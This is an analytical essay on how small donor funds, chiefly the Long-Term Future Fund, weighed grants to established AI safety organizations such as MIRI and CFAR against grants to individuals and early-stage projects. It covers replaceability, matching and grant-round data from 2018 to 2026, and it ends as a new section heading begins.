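# Whether small AI safety funds should back established organizations or early-stage projects

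## The Long-Term Future Fund and the choice it faced

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and granted them to people working to reduce catastrophic risks, mostly from artificial intelligence. It ran from 2017 to 2026 on EA Funds, a donation platform of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Donors left the choice of grants to a manager, and later to a small team, who knew the field better and had more time to study it.

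The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out between $1 million and $1.8 million a year from 2018 to 2020. A fund of that size can add to the budgets of established organizations, which have staff, a public track record and their own fundraising. It can also pay for early-stage projects: individuals, new groups and pilots that have little track record and usually ask for well under $150,000. The LTFF did both, in proportions that varied widely between grant rounds, and its managers and donors argued in public about which was the better use of additional money.

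Much of that argument concerned three organizations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, does mathematical and computer science research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. By 2020 it kept much of this research private, which made its work hard for outsiders to judge. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. It hopes to help promising people reason better and find high-impact work, including work on existential risk. Ought was a nonprofit that tried to use alignment ideas in real applications. Manifund, a grant platform, describes Ought's research as dealing with deliberation and amplification, which roughly means building good answers to hard questions out of many smaller steps of reasoning.

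### The larger funders nearby

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the biggest funder in the field. It gives away many millions a year, mostly from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and rarely makes very small grants. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years and said it planned to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It also had close ties to the LTFF. The fund's first manager worked at Open Philanthropy, a later chair took a job there, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for EA Funds until the two began to separate.

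The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for a few wealthy donors, among them Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (SFF, 2020) describes a round in which six "recommenders" entered in a spreadsheet their estimates of how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. One of them was Oliver Habryka, then an LTFF manager. The LTFF later received money from Tallinn too, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports $675,000 from him through SFF. So the LTFF partly competed with the large donors and partly passed their money on to projects too small for their own staff.

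### What a small gift changes

The marginal value of funding is the good that the next dollar does. It can be low even for an organization whose past spending did a lot of good on average, if the organization has already paid for its best work. Room for more funding is the amount an organization can still use before the marginal value falls sharply. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have given the money anyway.

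Suppose an organization needs $50,000 to hire a researcher, and a large donor will cover any shortfall at the end of the year. If a small fund gives the $50,000, the organization hires the researcher, as it would have anyway, and the large donor has $50,000 left over. In effect, the small fund has paid for whatever the large donor supports next.

Each donor in this position has a reason to keep quiet and wait for the other. In *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, called for donors to be honest and split the funding gap evenly. It also had its largest funder commit money before the giving season began, so that later gifts from individuals would add to a charity's total income. Over longer periods, it accepted that some gifts would inevitably offset others.

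Splitting works less well if an unfilled gap carries over from year to year. Suppose a large donor fills half of the remaining gap each year. A gift of $50,000 shrinks next year's gap by $50,000, so the large donor gives $25,000 less that year, $12,500 less the year after, and $6,250 less in the third year. After those three years, the organization is only $6,250 better off than it would have been without the gift, an eighth of the original amount.

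In general, if a share *r* of a gift replaces someone else's money, the value of each dollar is

(1 − *r*) × *m*₁ + *r* × *m*₂

where *m*₁ is the marginal value at the recipient and *m*₂ is the marginal value of whatever the other donor does with the money it saves. A high *r* is harmless if the other donor has good uses for the money. It does mean that the small fund has added little judgment of its own. The same formula applies to a grant to an individual, and most of the dispute over small funds comes down to guesses about *r* and *m*₁ in the two cases.

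### One manager, 2017–18

Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund alone at first. In 2017 he made a single grant of about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was then new. The fund's balance grew to around $1 million by mid-2018, helped by a rush of cryptocurrency donations.

That April, Beckstead had told donors that he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects, so he was not reviewing them. He worried less about wasting money than about the harm a badly vetted project could do. Such a project might represent important ideas poorly, or it might fail but linger, keeping a better project from taking its place. He referred these applicants to EA Grants, another CEA program, but donors who checked found it closed to applications.

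Beckstead emptied the fund in one round in August 2018. His grant rationale, *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018), lists $488,994 for MIRI, $174,021 for CFAR, $162,537 for CEA itself and $91,450 for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers and suggested that the recipients use the money to save their employees' time, for example on better electronics or childcare. One of his reasons was that their work was "much less funding constrained than it used to be". That is an odd reason for a $917,000 payout, because it suggests that the recipients had limited room for more funding in their main work, though Beckstead did think that they undervalued staff time. MIRI (2018) announced its share alongside a $1.02 million donation from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, the second gift of about that size in two years.

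Donors had already begun to complain on the Effective Altruism Forum about the fund's long delays, the little attention it got, and above all its preference for established groups. The fund's web page had discouraged donations from people who preferred to support established organizations, saying the manager had a record of backing newer ones. Beckstead replied that he regretted the wording. He explained that he had met fewer promising new groups than he expected and could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy.

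The last point was the most damaging. If Open Philanthropy would have made the same grants, *r* was close to 1, and one commenter concluded that giving to the fund was about as good as giving to Open Philanthropy. Others pointed out that any donor could have guessed these recipients without a manager's help. Some donors defended Beckstead, saying they gave to the fund precisely because choosing organizations was his day job.

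### How the mix moved under the new team

In October 2018 CEA replaced Beckstead with a team of five: Matt Fallshaw as chair, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. CEA acknowledged that donors' complaints had prompted much of the change. The new team had ties to the established groups, since Fallshaw was spending almost half his working time on MIRI projects. He left in mid-2019 and Wage became chair, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). The managers recommended grants, and CEA checked them for legality and scope before paying.

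The team's first round was small and hurried. In EA Funds' payout report *November 2018* (2018), the team estimated that it could find about $800,000 a year of small projects worth funding. It tentatively suggested giving 40% of the fund's money to smaller projects and 60% to established organizations, which would have brought the total to about $2 million a year. The actual grants did not follow this split.

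| Round | Total | Of which to established organizations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 (Beckstead) | $917,002 | $917,002: MIRI, CFAR, CEA, 80,000 Hours | 100% |
| November 2018 | $95,500 | $50,000: MIRI, Ought | 52% |
| April 2019 | $875,150 | $250,000: CFAR, MIRI, Ought | 29% |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | none | 0% |
| November 2019 | $471,000 | none | 0% |
| April 2020 | $488,350 | $268,200: 80,000 Hours, MIRI, Rethink Priorities | 55% |
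| September 2020 | $394,200 | $200,000: Center for Human-Compatible AI, AI Impacts, Center for Election Science | 51% |
| November 2020 | $505,000 | none | 0% |

The April 2019 round set off most of the later argument. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after the month-long application period had ended, so the managers reopened applications for another two weeks. EA Funds' payout report *April 2019* (2019) lists $150,000 for CFAR and $50,000 each for MIRI and Ought. The other 18 grants averaged about $35,000 and paid for things like independent research, a forecasting platform and YouTube videos on AI alignment. The forum version has a higher total, $923,150, because it includes two grants that the managers recommended but CEA had not approved. Private donors eventually paid for both projects, so other donors can replace a fund's money for small projects too, at least once the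 fund has publicly recommended them.

The figure for August 2019 is zero partly because the fund did not pay another $150,000 that its managers had recommended for CFAR. EA Funds' payout report *August 2019* (2019) lists this grant among the recommendations that went unpaid because the applicants had found other money or changed their plans. If the fund had paid it, CFAR alone would have received 27% of the round.

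In November 2019 the LTFF's money went mostly to individuals, with some going to a few small groups such as the AI Safety Camp, a training program for new researchers. Habryka gave the total as $471,000 in *Long-Term Future Fund*, while the official page, Habryka (2019), lists $466,000; the difference comes from two grants. When a reader asked who was supposed to fund medium-sized groups, Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy and SFF were concentrating on larger organizations, which left mostly small projects for the LTFF.

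Five months later, three organizations received more than half of the round, if its total was the $488,350 stated in EA Funds' payout report *April 2020* (2020). The grants listed in that report add up to $552,900, which would make their share 49%. In EA Funds' payout report *May 2021* (2021), the managers put their spending for all of 2020 at $1.4 million, which fits the lower total slightly better.

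The September 2020 round is harder to classify. In EA Funds' payout report *September 2020* (2020), the managers restated their policy of favoring small projects and individuals over large organizations, but the report shows that 51% of the money went to three organizations. None of the three was large in the way MIRI was. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted one research engineer. The $75,000 for AI Impacts, which studies how advanced AI may develop, was about a fifth of that group's budget. The managers described the AI Impacts grant as something like a "fair share" based on the fund's place among the field's donors, which is a version of GiveWell's split. If only the Berkeley center counts as established, established organizations' share of the money drops to 19%.

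By November 2020 the fund had again stopped making grants to organizations. All the grants in EA Funds' payout report *November 2020* (2020) went to individuals, except $32,660 for a summer program at Cambridge. Grants to individuals were also no longer always small. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, received up to $150,000 for a doctorate, as much as CFAR had received in April 2019.

The new team's seven rounds total about $3.2 million, with just under a quarter going to established organizations on the broad count. That is far below the 60% the team had floated at the start, and even further from Beckstead's practice. No single round is a good guide to the policy, since April 2020 alone suggests that the fund preferred organizations, while the round before it suggests the opposite.

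Some donors were unhappy with the shift. In a 2020 survey, donors rated their likelihood of recommending the fund to a friend at 6.5 out of 10 on average, and some asked for grants to established, reputable institutions. Two years earlier, the loudest complaint had been that the fund gave grants only to such institutions.

### Growth and closure

The fund then outgrew its size when the question first came up. It moved from fixed rounds to rolling applications in 2021. According to a later advertisement, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, it had distributed more than $10 million in the previous year. By the time it closed in 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each.

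Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, and the other managers stepped down together. The closing post, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gives several reasons, offered as its author's personal view. Few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, whereas by 2026 several funders ran high-volume programs. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable than grantmaking. Small grants need dedicated staff to process them, but the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organizations. The author doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep views of the field. Some of the grants the author was most excited about, to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, also caused legal friction, which took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to risk.

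Two of these reasons bear on the choice, though none of them shows that early-stage grants had failed. Funding individuals carries legal and administrative costs, which a donor should count when comparing a $35,000 grant with a $50,000 check to MIRI. The arrival of other funders matters more, because it raises *r* for small projects, whose main attraction had been that nobody else would fund them.

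The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers assigned a quarter of it, about $0.9 million, to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at CEA for early-stage work. They kept the remaining $2.8 million or so under their own direction for existing applicants and other long-term projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform where several funders consider the same pool of applications. They could have wound the fund up much faster by writing a few large checks to known organizations, so the decision suggests that they still believed in small projects. This is weak evidence, however, because they also felt bound to honor the purposes for which donors had given, they had a queue of applicants waiting, and the Commons is open to organizations of any size.

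The platform's rules may matter more to a small fund today than the managers' preference. When several funders on the Commons want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both in the first round, which expects to pay out $15 million to $25 million, and the managers have imported most of the LTFF's open applications into it. Some of the field's largest donors can now see the small projects in that pool, so a small fund deciding whether to back one has to consider what those donors would have done without it.

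## The case for giving more to established organizations

The fullest argument for giving established organizations more money is Oliver Habryka's April 2019 explanation of why the LTFF was giving MIRI $50,000, published in the EA Funds report on that grant round.

Habryka rated MIRI very highly. He thought it was trying to develop a basic theory of intelligent agents, on the scale of Turing's or Shannon's work, and was making real progress, though he was unsure how fast. His main example was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He also valued the character of MIRI's core staff, who had worked on alignment when it brought them little money or status, so he expected them to make good decisions even when he could not follow their reasons.

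Donors in effective altruism, he wrote, have commonly given to an organization only when it could show room for more funding, or when money was its main bottleneck. They compare the next dollar with a dollar given earlier in the organization's life, and they stop once the returns have fallen far enough. Habryka doubted that this was right. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The impact of causes, people and projects has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few cases account for most of the total. Habryka guessed that it was log-normal, meaning that projects differ by multiples and not by fixed amounts.
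2. Much of what makes a project good stays constant over its life: its core staff, its philosophy and the problem it chose.
3. These constant factors determine a large part of the marginal value of funding. Some good projects may run into steeply diminishing returns early on, but most probably do not.
4. Donors should therefore expect their best guesses to deserve a lot more money, even after those projects have grown.

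Whether step 4 follows depends on how much better the best projects are and how fast returns fall as a budget grows. Habryka gave no figure for either, but a simple model shows roughly what they would have to be. Suppose that a project with a budget of *x* does *q* × ln(*x*) good, where *q* is a constant for each project. Each doubling of the budget then adds the same amount of good, and the next dollar adds about *q*/*x*. Donors do the most good when *q*/*x* is equal across projects, so a project with ten times the *q* of another should have ten times its budget.

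Habryka's 2026 funding platform works on the same principle, without assuming any particular curve. In *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators give the order in which they would distribute money. They would give all of it to the best project until the next dollar would do as much good at the second-best, then divide further money between the two, and so on.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies a budget of about $2.5 million a year. The most common grant to an individual in April 2019 was $30,000. In this model, the next dollar should have gone to MIRI only if MIRI was at least about 83 times as good as the individual's project, and that multiple rises as MIRI grows.

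That is possible if the distribution of project quality has a heavy enough tail. If each standard deviation multiplies a project's quality by about 7, then around one project in 75 is at least 83 times as good as the median. If it multiplies quality by only 2.7, the figure is about one in 200,000. The fund also tried to pick individuals who were well above the median, which makes the comparison harder for MIRI. The argument is valid, but it depends on very large differences in quality, which nobody had measured.

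### Three reasons for doubt

Habryka raised three problems with his own argument. The most serious is that donors may be unable to tell which projects are far better than the rest. If an evaluator's errors are as large as the real differences between projects, a project that looks 83 times as good as the median is more likely to be about 9 times as good, because some of its apparent lead is luck. A long track record should make these errors smaller, which favors established organizations. MIRI had less of this advantage because its results were hard for outsiders to judge.

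Open Philanthropy had run into the same difficulty. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017), it had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made its first grant, $500,000 in 2016. It then received a very positive review of the work on logical induction from one outstanding machine learning researcher, which was a large part of its reason for the $3.75 million grant. The views of most of its technical advisors still left it skeptical, but it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Habryka reasoned in the same way, relied partly on the same result, and listed Open Philanthropy's backing among his reasons for trusting MIRI, so the two donors' support was less independent than it might look.

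Habryka was also concerned that it may take years of work before anyone can estimate an organization's impact accurately. Donors who back only their current favorites will never find out whether something else would have been better, so it can be worth supporting a broad range of groups for a while. This only helps if someone follows up on the results and moves money accordingly.

He also worried that money can do harm. An organization with more money than it can use may hire too many people or lose focus, and large sums attract people who are after the money. Heavy funding of one group can also distort the field around it. These are good reasons for a donor to hesitate over giving $5 million, but they hardly apply to $50,000.

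### Why the grant was only $50,000

The amount depended more on MIRI's other funding than on these doubts. Habryka considered MIRI's funding solid and thought more money would do less good there than elsewhere. In February 2019, the month before the LTFF paid out, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, according to a Good Ventures page. The LTFF's $50,000 was less than 2% of that.

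Habryka added that he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away. So the argument from constant factors applies mainly to large donors. If the best organizations deserve several times their present budgets, only a large donor can supply the difference, and a small fund's gift either makes no visible change or saves the large donor some money.

Habryka's view that returns at good organizations mostly fall slowly is in some tension with his view that MIRI's next dollar was worth noticeably less than its earlier ones. He said he was "confused about the marginal value of giving MIRI more money" and planned to think about it before the next round. That round, in August 2019, included no grant to MIRI. In the EA Funds report on it, he called the grants a much better use of money than donating to the largest organizations in the field, even though he thought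 they were about 25% less cost-effective than April's.

### CFAR and the argument from rescue

CFAR received $150,000 in April 2019, three times as much as MIRI, although Habryka had far more doubts about CFAR. He thought its introductory workshops had done a lot of good in the past by spreading habits of careful reasoning through the community, making some people better at their jobs, and bringing others into work on existential risk.

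He was much less sure about CFAR's future. He said that all of its founding staff and many other early employees had left, and he expects organizations to get a lot worse when that happens. He listed its executive director, Anna Salamon, as less involved, but after talking to her he was no longer certain of this. The remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops, which he considered one of CFAR's best ways to have an impact, and CFAR was struggling to attract top talent.

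A project's past success helps predict what more funding will achieve if factors such as its core staff stay the same as it grows. CFAR's core staff had changed, so its past success was a weaker guide, and the argument for funding it had to rest on something else.

The case for the CFAR grant came from the risk of losing the organization. CFAR had not run a fundraiser the previous autumn because it believed it had made serious mistakes over a panel it had set up to handle community disputes. It felt that asking the community for money before investigating and publishing a statement would be in poor taste. Habryka agreed with that decision, but it left CFAR unusually short of money. He thought there was a good chance that, without a grant, CFAR would have to let many of its staff go or take some other irreversible step. He chose an amount that would carry CFAR to the next grant round and give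 him time to study its plans.

This is a better argument for a small fund than the one about MIRI. A modest sum can have a large effect if it keeps an organization from breaking up, and CFAR's shortage had a specific cause that was not simply other donors' judgment of its work. But the argument supports temporary funding rather than regular support, and the value of that funding depends on whether CFAR was still worth saving. Habryka said he had not had enough time to form a confident view on that.

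Habryka also disclosed a tie to the recipient, CFAR. He ran LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR gave LessWrong operational support. He wrote that LessWrong did its own hiring and fundraising and that he felt no pressure to hold back criticism of CFAR as an organization, though working in the same building made him slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals. His criticisms were fairly harsh, but the case for urgency relied a good deal on his own impressions of CFAR, which donors could not easily check.

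When he recommended the second $150,000 in August, he still found CFAR's long-term plans hard to assess and relied mostly on his trust in its judgment. A private donor offered the same amount before CEA had finished its checks, so the fund did not pay.

That second grant was almost fully replaceable, with *r* close to 1. If the fund had paid first, the private donor could have kept the $150,000 or given it elsewhere, and nobody would have seen that the fund's money had changed little at CFAR. Replaceability usually stays hidden like this, and it was visible here only because the private donor moved faster.

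The implications for the April grant are less clear. The same donor, or another one, might have funded CFAR then too, in which case CFAR was never in much danger. Or the April grant might have kept CFAR going until someone else was ready to fund it. The second possibility fits Habryka's account of the finances better, but I know of no evidence that settles the question.

### Ought and the grants of 2020

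In explaining the April 2019 grant of $50,000 to Ought, Matt Wage largely repeated the reasons his fellow managers had given in the previous round. They found Ought's approach interesting and worth trying, and thought its team was strong. The grant was small because they believed Ought needed good hires more than money, and it was partly meant to show other applicants what kind of organization the fund was likely to support. Wage added that Ought was trying to diversify its funding, almost all of which came from two sources.

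Neither of these purposes calls for a large grant. A signal to applicants works about as well at $10,000 as at $50,000. A third funder makes an organization a little safer only if it could give enough to matter when one of the other two left. The Ought example therefore offers only weak support for giving established organizations more, though it does support giving them something.

A year later the fund made three grants to organizations, and the EA Funds report on the April 2020 round gives quite different reasons for each. Helen Toner, who wrote the case for giving MIRI $100,000, called it hard to evaluate, partly because much of its public work fits no existing discipline. She relied on its team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and the acceptance of one of its decision theory papers by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal. The acceptance is useful evidence because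 the journal's reviewers had no stake in MIRI.

All of this supports the claim that MIRI did good work. But Toner did not discuss what another $100,000 would add, which was the question Habryka had got stuck on. That question had also become harder to answer. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* (2020) records a $7,703,750 grant to MIRI in the same month, 77 times the size of the LTFF's.

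Wage's case for giving $100,000 to 80,000 Hours was stronger on this point. He said the share of people in effective altruism who reported first hearing of the movement through 80,000 Hours had risen from 9% to 25% in the years after 2016, making it the largest single source of recruits in 2018. He added that 80,000 Hours had missed its fundraising target and seemed to be running out of plausible funders. If so, *r* was low and the money would pay for work the organization had already planned.

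He made a similar argument for granting $68,200 to Rethink Priorities, a research organization, for work on nuclear weapons and AI arms control. Its work on long-term risks had less funding than most other groups in the area, and he thought it unlikely to grow without the grant. Rethink Priorities also published its results often, so donors could soon judge the quality of its research. This partly addresses Habryka's worry about information, because donors can learn as much from an established organization as from a new one if it publishes its work.

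### Gooen's case for mid-sized groups

Ozzie Gooen built forecasting tools and had received $70,000 from the LTFF in April 2019. He was more concerned about groups with 3 to 40 staff than about MIRI and 80,000 Hours, which were well known to large donors. He was the reader who had questioned Habryka about such groups after the November round, because he had noticed that few of the fund's recipients were large or received repeated grants. The two debated this in January 2020.

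He argued in part that organizations get more out of the same money than individuals do. He was more comfortable giving an organization money to hire someone than paying that person to work alone, because the organization can provide mentoring, resources and a reputation. It may also know more about its specialty than a general grantmaker. For the same reason, he preferred to fund groups that make their own grants. He guessed that $40,000 would do more good if a specialist group granted it than if a fund gave it directly to similar individuals.

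Gooen also had the impression that large donors gave sporadically and explained little to the groups they supported. Several mid-sized organizations he knew had received very little from Open Philanthropy, or single grants with no clear sign of what would follow. Of about seven organizations he was close to, around half seemed frustrated with their funding. He admitted that this evidence was anonymous and anecdotal, and it is a small sample from one person's contacts. He thought a fund that gave dependable, medium-sized grants could be very useful to such organizations.

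Gooen conceded the main counterargument, that individuals may be so much more neglected than organizations that funding them is still the better use of the next dollar, even if organizations are more efficient. He could accept this up to some level of spending, and suggested that the LTFF might start moving to larger projects at around $4 million a year.

Habryka replied that the fund received few applications from mid-sized organizations and that those it did receive, except Rethink Priorities, were not competitive with the smaller projects. After a private exchange about specific examples, he reported that the two had come to agree more and that both valued mid-sized organizations pretty highly. He also said that the fund had supported a significant fraction of the few that applied. The AI Safety Camp, for instance, received three grants totaling $95,000 in 2019. The fund would probably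 have supported Rethink Priorities two rounds earlier if another funder had not done so first, and it gave Rethink Priorities a grant three months after this exchange.

In the end they disagreed mostly about the facts of supply. A shortage of applications is weak evidence that mid-sized groups did not need the money, because a group could reasonably have looked at the fund's recent grants and decided that applying was not worthwhile. Habryka's judgment that the applications were rarely competitive is better evidence, but he did not publish the comparisons behind it.

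### When a large donor pays half

Gooen also pointed out that Open Philanthropy generally provided at most half of an organization's revenue, and that it was not always clear who should provide the rest. This could be a strong reason for small donors to support organizations, because if Open Philanthropy pays half of whatever a group spends, each outside dollar brings in another from Open Philanthropy.

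A one-for-one match makes *r* equal to −1 in the replaceability formula, so the gift is worth 2*m*₁ − *m*₂. The matching dollar comes out of whatever else Open Philanthropy would have supported, so the match makes the gift more valuable only if the group is a better use of money than that alternative.

In practice the limit was looser than Gooen suggested. Open Philanthropy had no rule against paying more than half of a group's budget, though it was uneasy about doing so because a group with a single funder becomes afraid of offending it and has nobody else to turn to. It paid more than half of the budgets of many groups in effective altruism, and sometimes 95%. It sometimes calculated its fair share from its portion of the money available for long-term causes, which often came to about two thirds. An outside dollar probably brought in some extra money, but less than a dollar. Where Open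 Philanthropy filled whatever gap remained, the outside dollar mostly saved Open Philanthropy money.

Since 2025, SFF has made some of its grants as pledges to match outside donations on published terms, with a stated rate (for example, two to one) and a fixed maximum. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* continues the program. A small fund that gives to an organization with such a pledge can estimate *r* with much less guesswork, as long as SFF would otherwise have withheld the matching money.

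The dependence that worried Gooen remains. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, and that if it withdrew from a group, often nobody else could become the group's main funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. But the digest also expects $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, so the gap is closing.

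According to the same digest, Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025, averaging nearly $1.8 million each. A fund with $1 million a year could not replace one grant of that size, but it could pay a mid-sized group's salaries for a few months while the group looked for another large donor, much as the LTFF did for CFAR in 2019.

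## The case for early-stage projects that large donors skip

In December 2020, days after the LTFF announced a round in which nearly all the money went to individuals, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked its managers why organizations had received so little. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many other donors avoided individuals and new groups, which often lack charity status, so gifts to them are not tax-deductible. CEA's legal structure got around this, and the managers knew enough people to find references for an unknown applicant quickly. He thought that without Open Philanthropy and SFF, much more of the fund's money would go to established organizations.

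So Habryka's preference for small projects depended on who else was giving. In the replaceability formula, he was claiming that *r* is low for a $30,000 grant to an individual, because hardly anyone else would make it. That claim doesn't address how much good the project does (*m*₁), and a large donor's lack of interest is a poor guide to that. Open Philanthropy might pass over a $30,000 application because reviewing it takes nearly as long as reviewing one for $3 million, or because the project isn't much good. A general minimum of $300,000 suggests that staff time was the main reason, since it excludes small projects regardless of quality.

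### What the next small grant buys

Some evidence on *m*₁ comes from 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund told donors what it would support depending on how much money it received. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5. Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score, and Linch Zhang combined real applications into fictional but representative examples.

With a budget of $1 million for six months, the fund would have paid a researcher with a machine learning doctorate $120,000 to spend a year on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. It would also have given a former research manager $32,000 to deal with a repetitive strain injury and explore independent research. With $5 million, it would have added $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish. With $10 million, it would also have funded a $2,000 travel grant for a student to present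 a paper that the fund's managers did not find particularly impactful.

The quality of the applications seems to fall off quite quickly, though the managers were guessing and warned that their scores were imprecise away from the cutoff. This drop matters less to a fund with $1 million a year, which could stay near the top of such a list if other funders have not already backed the best applications.

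According to the same appeal to donors, about 40% of the LTFF's money had historically come from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had therefore not entirely neglected small projects, since it helped pay for them and left the reviewing to the LTFF. In 2023 it replaced its direct grants with a temporary match of two dollars for every dollar that others gave. By the same reasoning as for a one-for-one match, a donated dollar was then worth 3*m*₁ − 2*m*₂. The LTFF told donors to count a matched dollar as one to three times an unmatched one, depending on how they valued Open Philanthropy's other grants.

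### From a first grant to a larger funder

In the discussion of the November 2019 grants, Habryka had given another reason for starting small. The LTFF would fund a project until it had enough results for Open Philanthropy, SFF or the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo to evaluate it more easily. A year later he compared this to venture capital. The large donors save time because they can look at results instead of proposals, and the small fund pays for most of the projects that fail.

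Roam Research, which makes note-taking software, is an early example. The fund gave it a second grant in November 2019 and planned to stop there, expecting investors to take over. They soon did, and Roam told Habryka that the security of the fund's grant had helped it raise the money. But these were commercial investors, who don't fund projects that will never make a profit.

Individuals can be passed over too. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who became one of the fund's managers in 2020, pointed out that firing people damages morale, so employers avoid applicants who might turn out to be either excellent or poor. A few months of funding lets such a person produce work that employers can evaluate.

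One reader worried that grantees might drift back to safer jobs when the money ran out. Gleave answered that the fund was happy to renew grants, as it had for Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos, though the bar was higher the second time. The managers sometimes forwarded applications to other funders but had no systematic way of finding grantees more money. Habryka said he was "pretty worried" about this too and had no great solution, but he was trying to get better at predicting which projects other funders would eventually support.

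If a small fund picks projects that Open Philanthropy will like, fewer of them will be left without later funding, but the fund gives up some of the independent judgment that was supposed to justify its existence. Founders adapt as well. One commenter admitted to having designed an organization to work well at a small size, because building one that is worthwhile only at a large size requires trusting that a large funder will want it later, and there was only one such funder.

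Treating the later money as free also overstates the small fund's impact. When Open Philanthropy takes over a project, it has less to spend on something else, so the small fund deserves credit only for how much more good that money does in the project than it would have done elsewhere.

### How long people should work alone

Gleave doubted that many people do great work independently for long, and he wanted a strong case that no organization would suit the applicant. He thought most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10–30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly, and that grants to individuals partly made up for this limit in the meantime. He guessed that the organizations' growth would overtake the supply of new talent in three to seven years, after which individuals would receive a smaller share of the fund's grants.

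A group of 20 that grows 10–30% a year can add two to six people a year, and a larger budget will not change that much. This limit weakens the case for giving the group more money, but it also makes individual grants look like a stopgap. Others in the discussion were more positive about independent work. One noted that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence about the applicant, and that the founders of the existing organizations had had no mentors in the field.

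Gleave's forecast looked poor over the next two years. Applications to the LTFF rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, much faster than 30% a year. This rise overstates the growth in talent, because part of it came from the switch to rolling applications, which made applying easier.

By late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund expected to make fewer grants to people at the very start of a career change. It said this was because new programs had taken over some of the early training, such as BlueDot Impact's courses and MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. But usually more than two thirds of each MATS cohort then applied to the fund, many with competitive applications, so the programs were also producing people who needed a grant before anyone hired them.

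### What a light review can handle

Habryka, one of the fund's managers, also argued that if a new group grew to a budget of $1 million a year, the fund could not judge its work well enough to justify paying its whole budget, or even $500,000 of it. Three groups at $500,000 each would also have taken almost all of the fund's money. He thought the fund's light process worked well for small projects and for established organizations that other evaluators were already following.

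This argument counts much less against giving to MIRI than against funding groups in between, because Open Philanthropy had studied MIRI at length and the managers could ask what it had found. Habryka had said in the 2019 discussion that groups of two to six employees were probably too small to be worth a large donor's attention, and that the LTFF might support some of them for years. At the fund's later rule of thumb of $100,000 per person per year, such a group costs $200,000 to $600,000 a year, so the larger ones would have needed about as much money as Habryka felt unable to oversee. They risked being too small for large donors and too large for the LTFF, and some of these groups were among the mid-sized organizations for which Gooen wanted steadier funding.

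Gleave said some applicants needed close oversight and advice, especially where the fund would supply much of an organization's budget. In around a third of these cases, the managers turned the applicant down because its direction did not excite them, though they thought a more hands-on donor might find it a good opportunity.

None of this shows that small funds in general are better at judging individuals. Habryka said the managers would learn to assess organizations if that became important again, and Gleave suggested splitting the fund into two teams. A fund whose manager has spent ten years running research groups might well be better at judging organizations.

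Relying on personal networks has its own problems. In 2023 a former manager was skeptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. Quick references are less helpful to applicants whom nobody in those circles knows, although such applicants are a large part of the reason for having an open fund.

Small grants also require many more decisions per dollar. In the year to March 2023 the LTFF made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, and its staffing had not kept up. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021, described the problem when she stepped down in 2023. Most managers worked three to ten hours a week on top of their main jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. By default, one manager assessed each application and someone else gave it a second look. Half of the applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, and the fund could not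 reliably meet urgent deadlines. Someone with a job offer that expires in two weeks may have to take the job, so a slow fund loses some of the people it was meant to help, which is rarely a problem with grants to established organizations.

### Larks's "tax"

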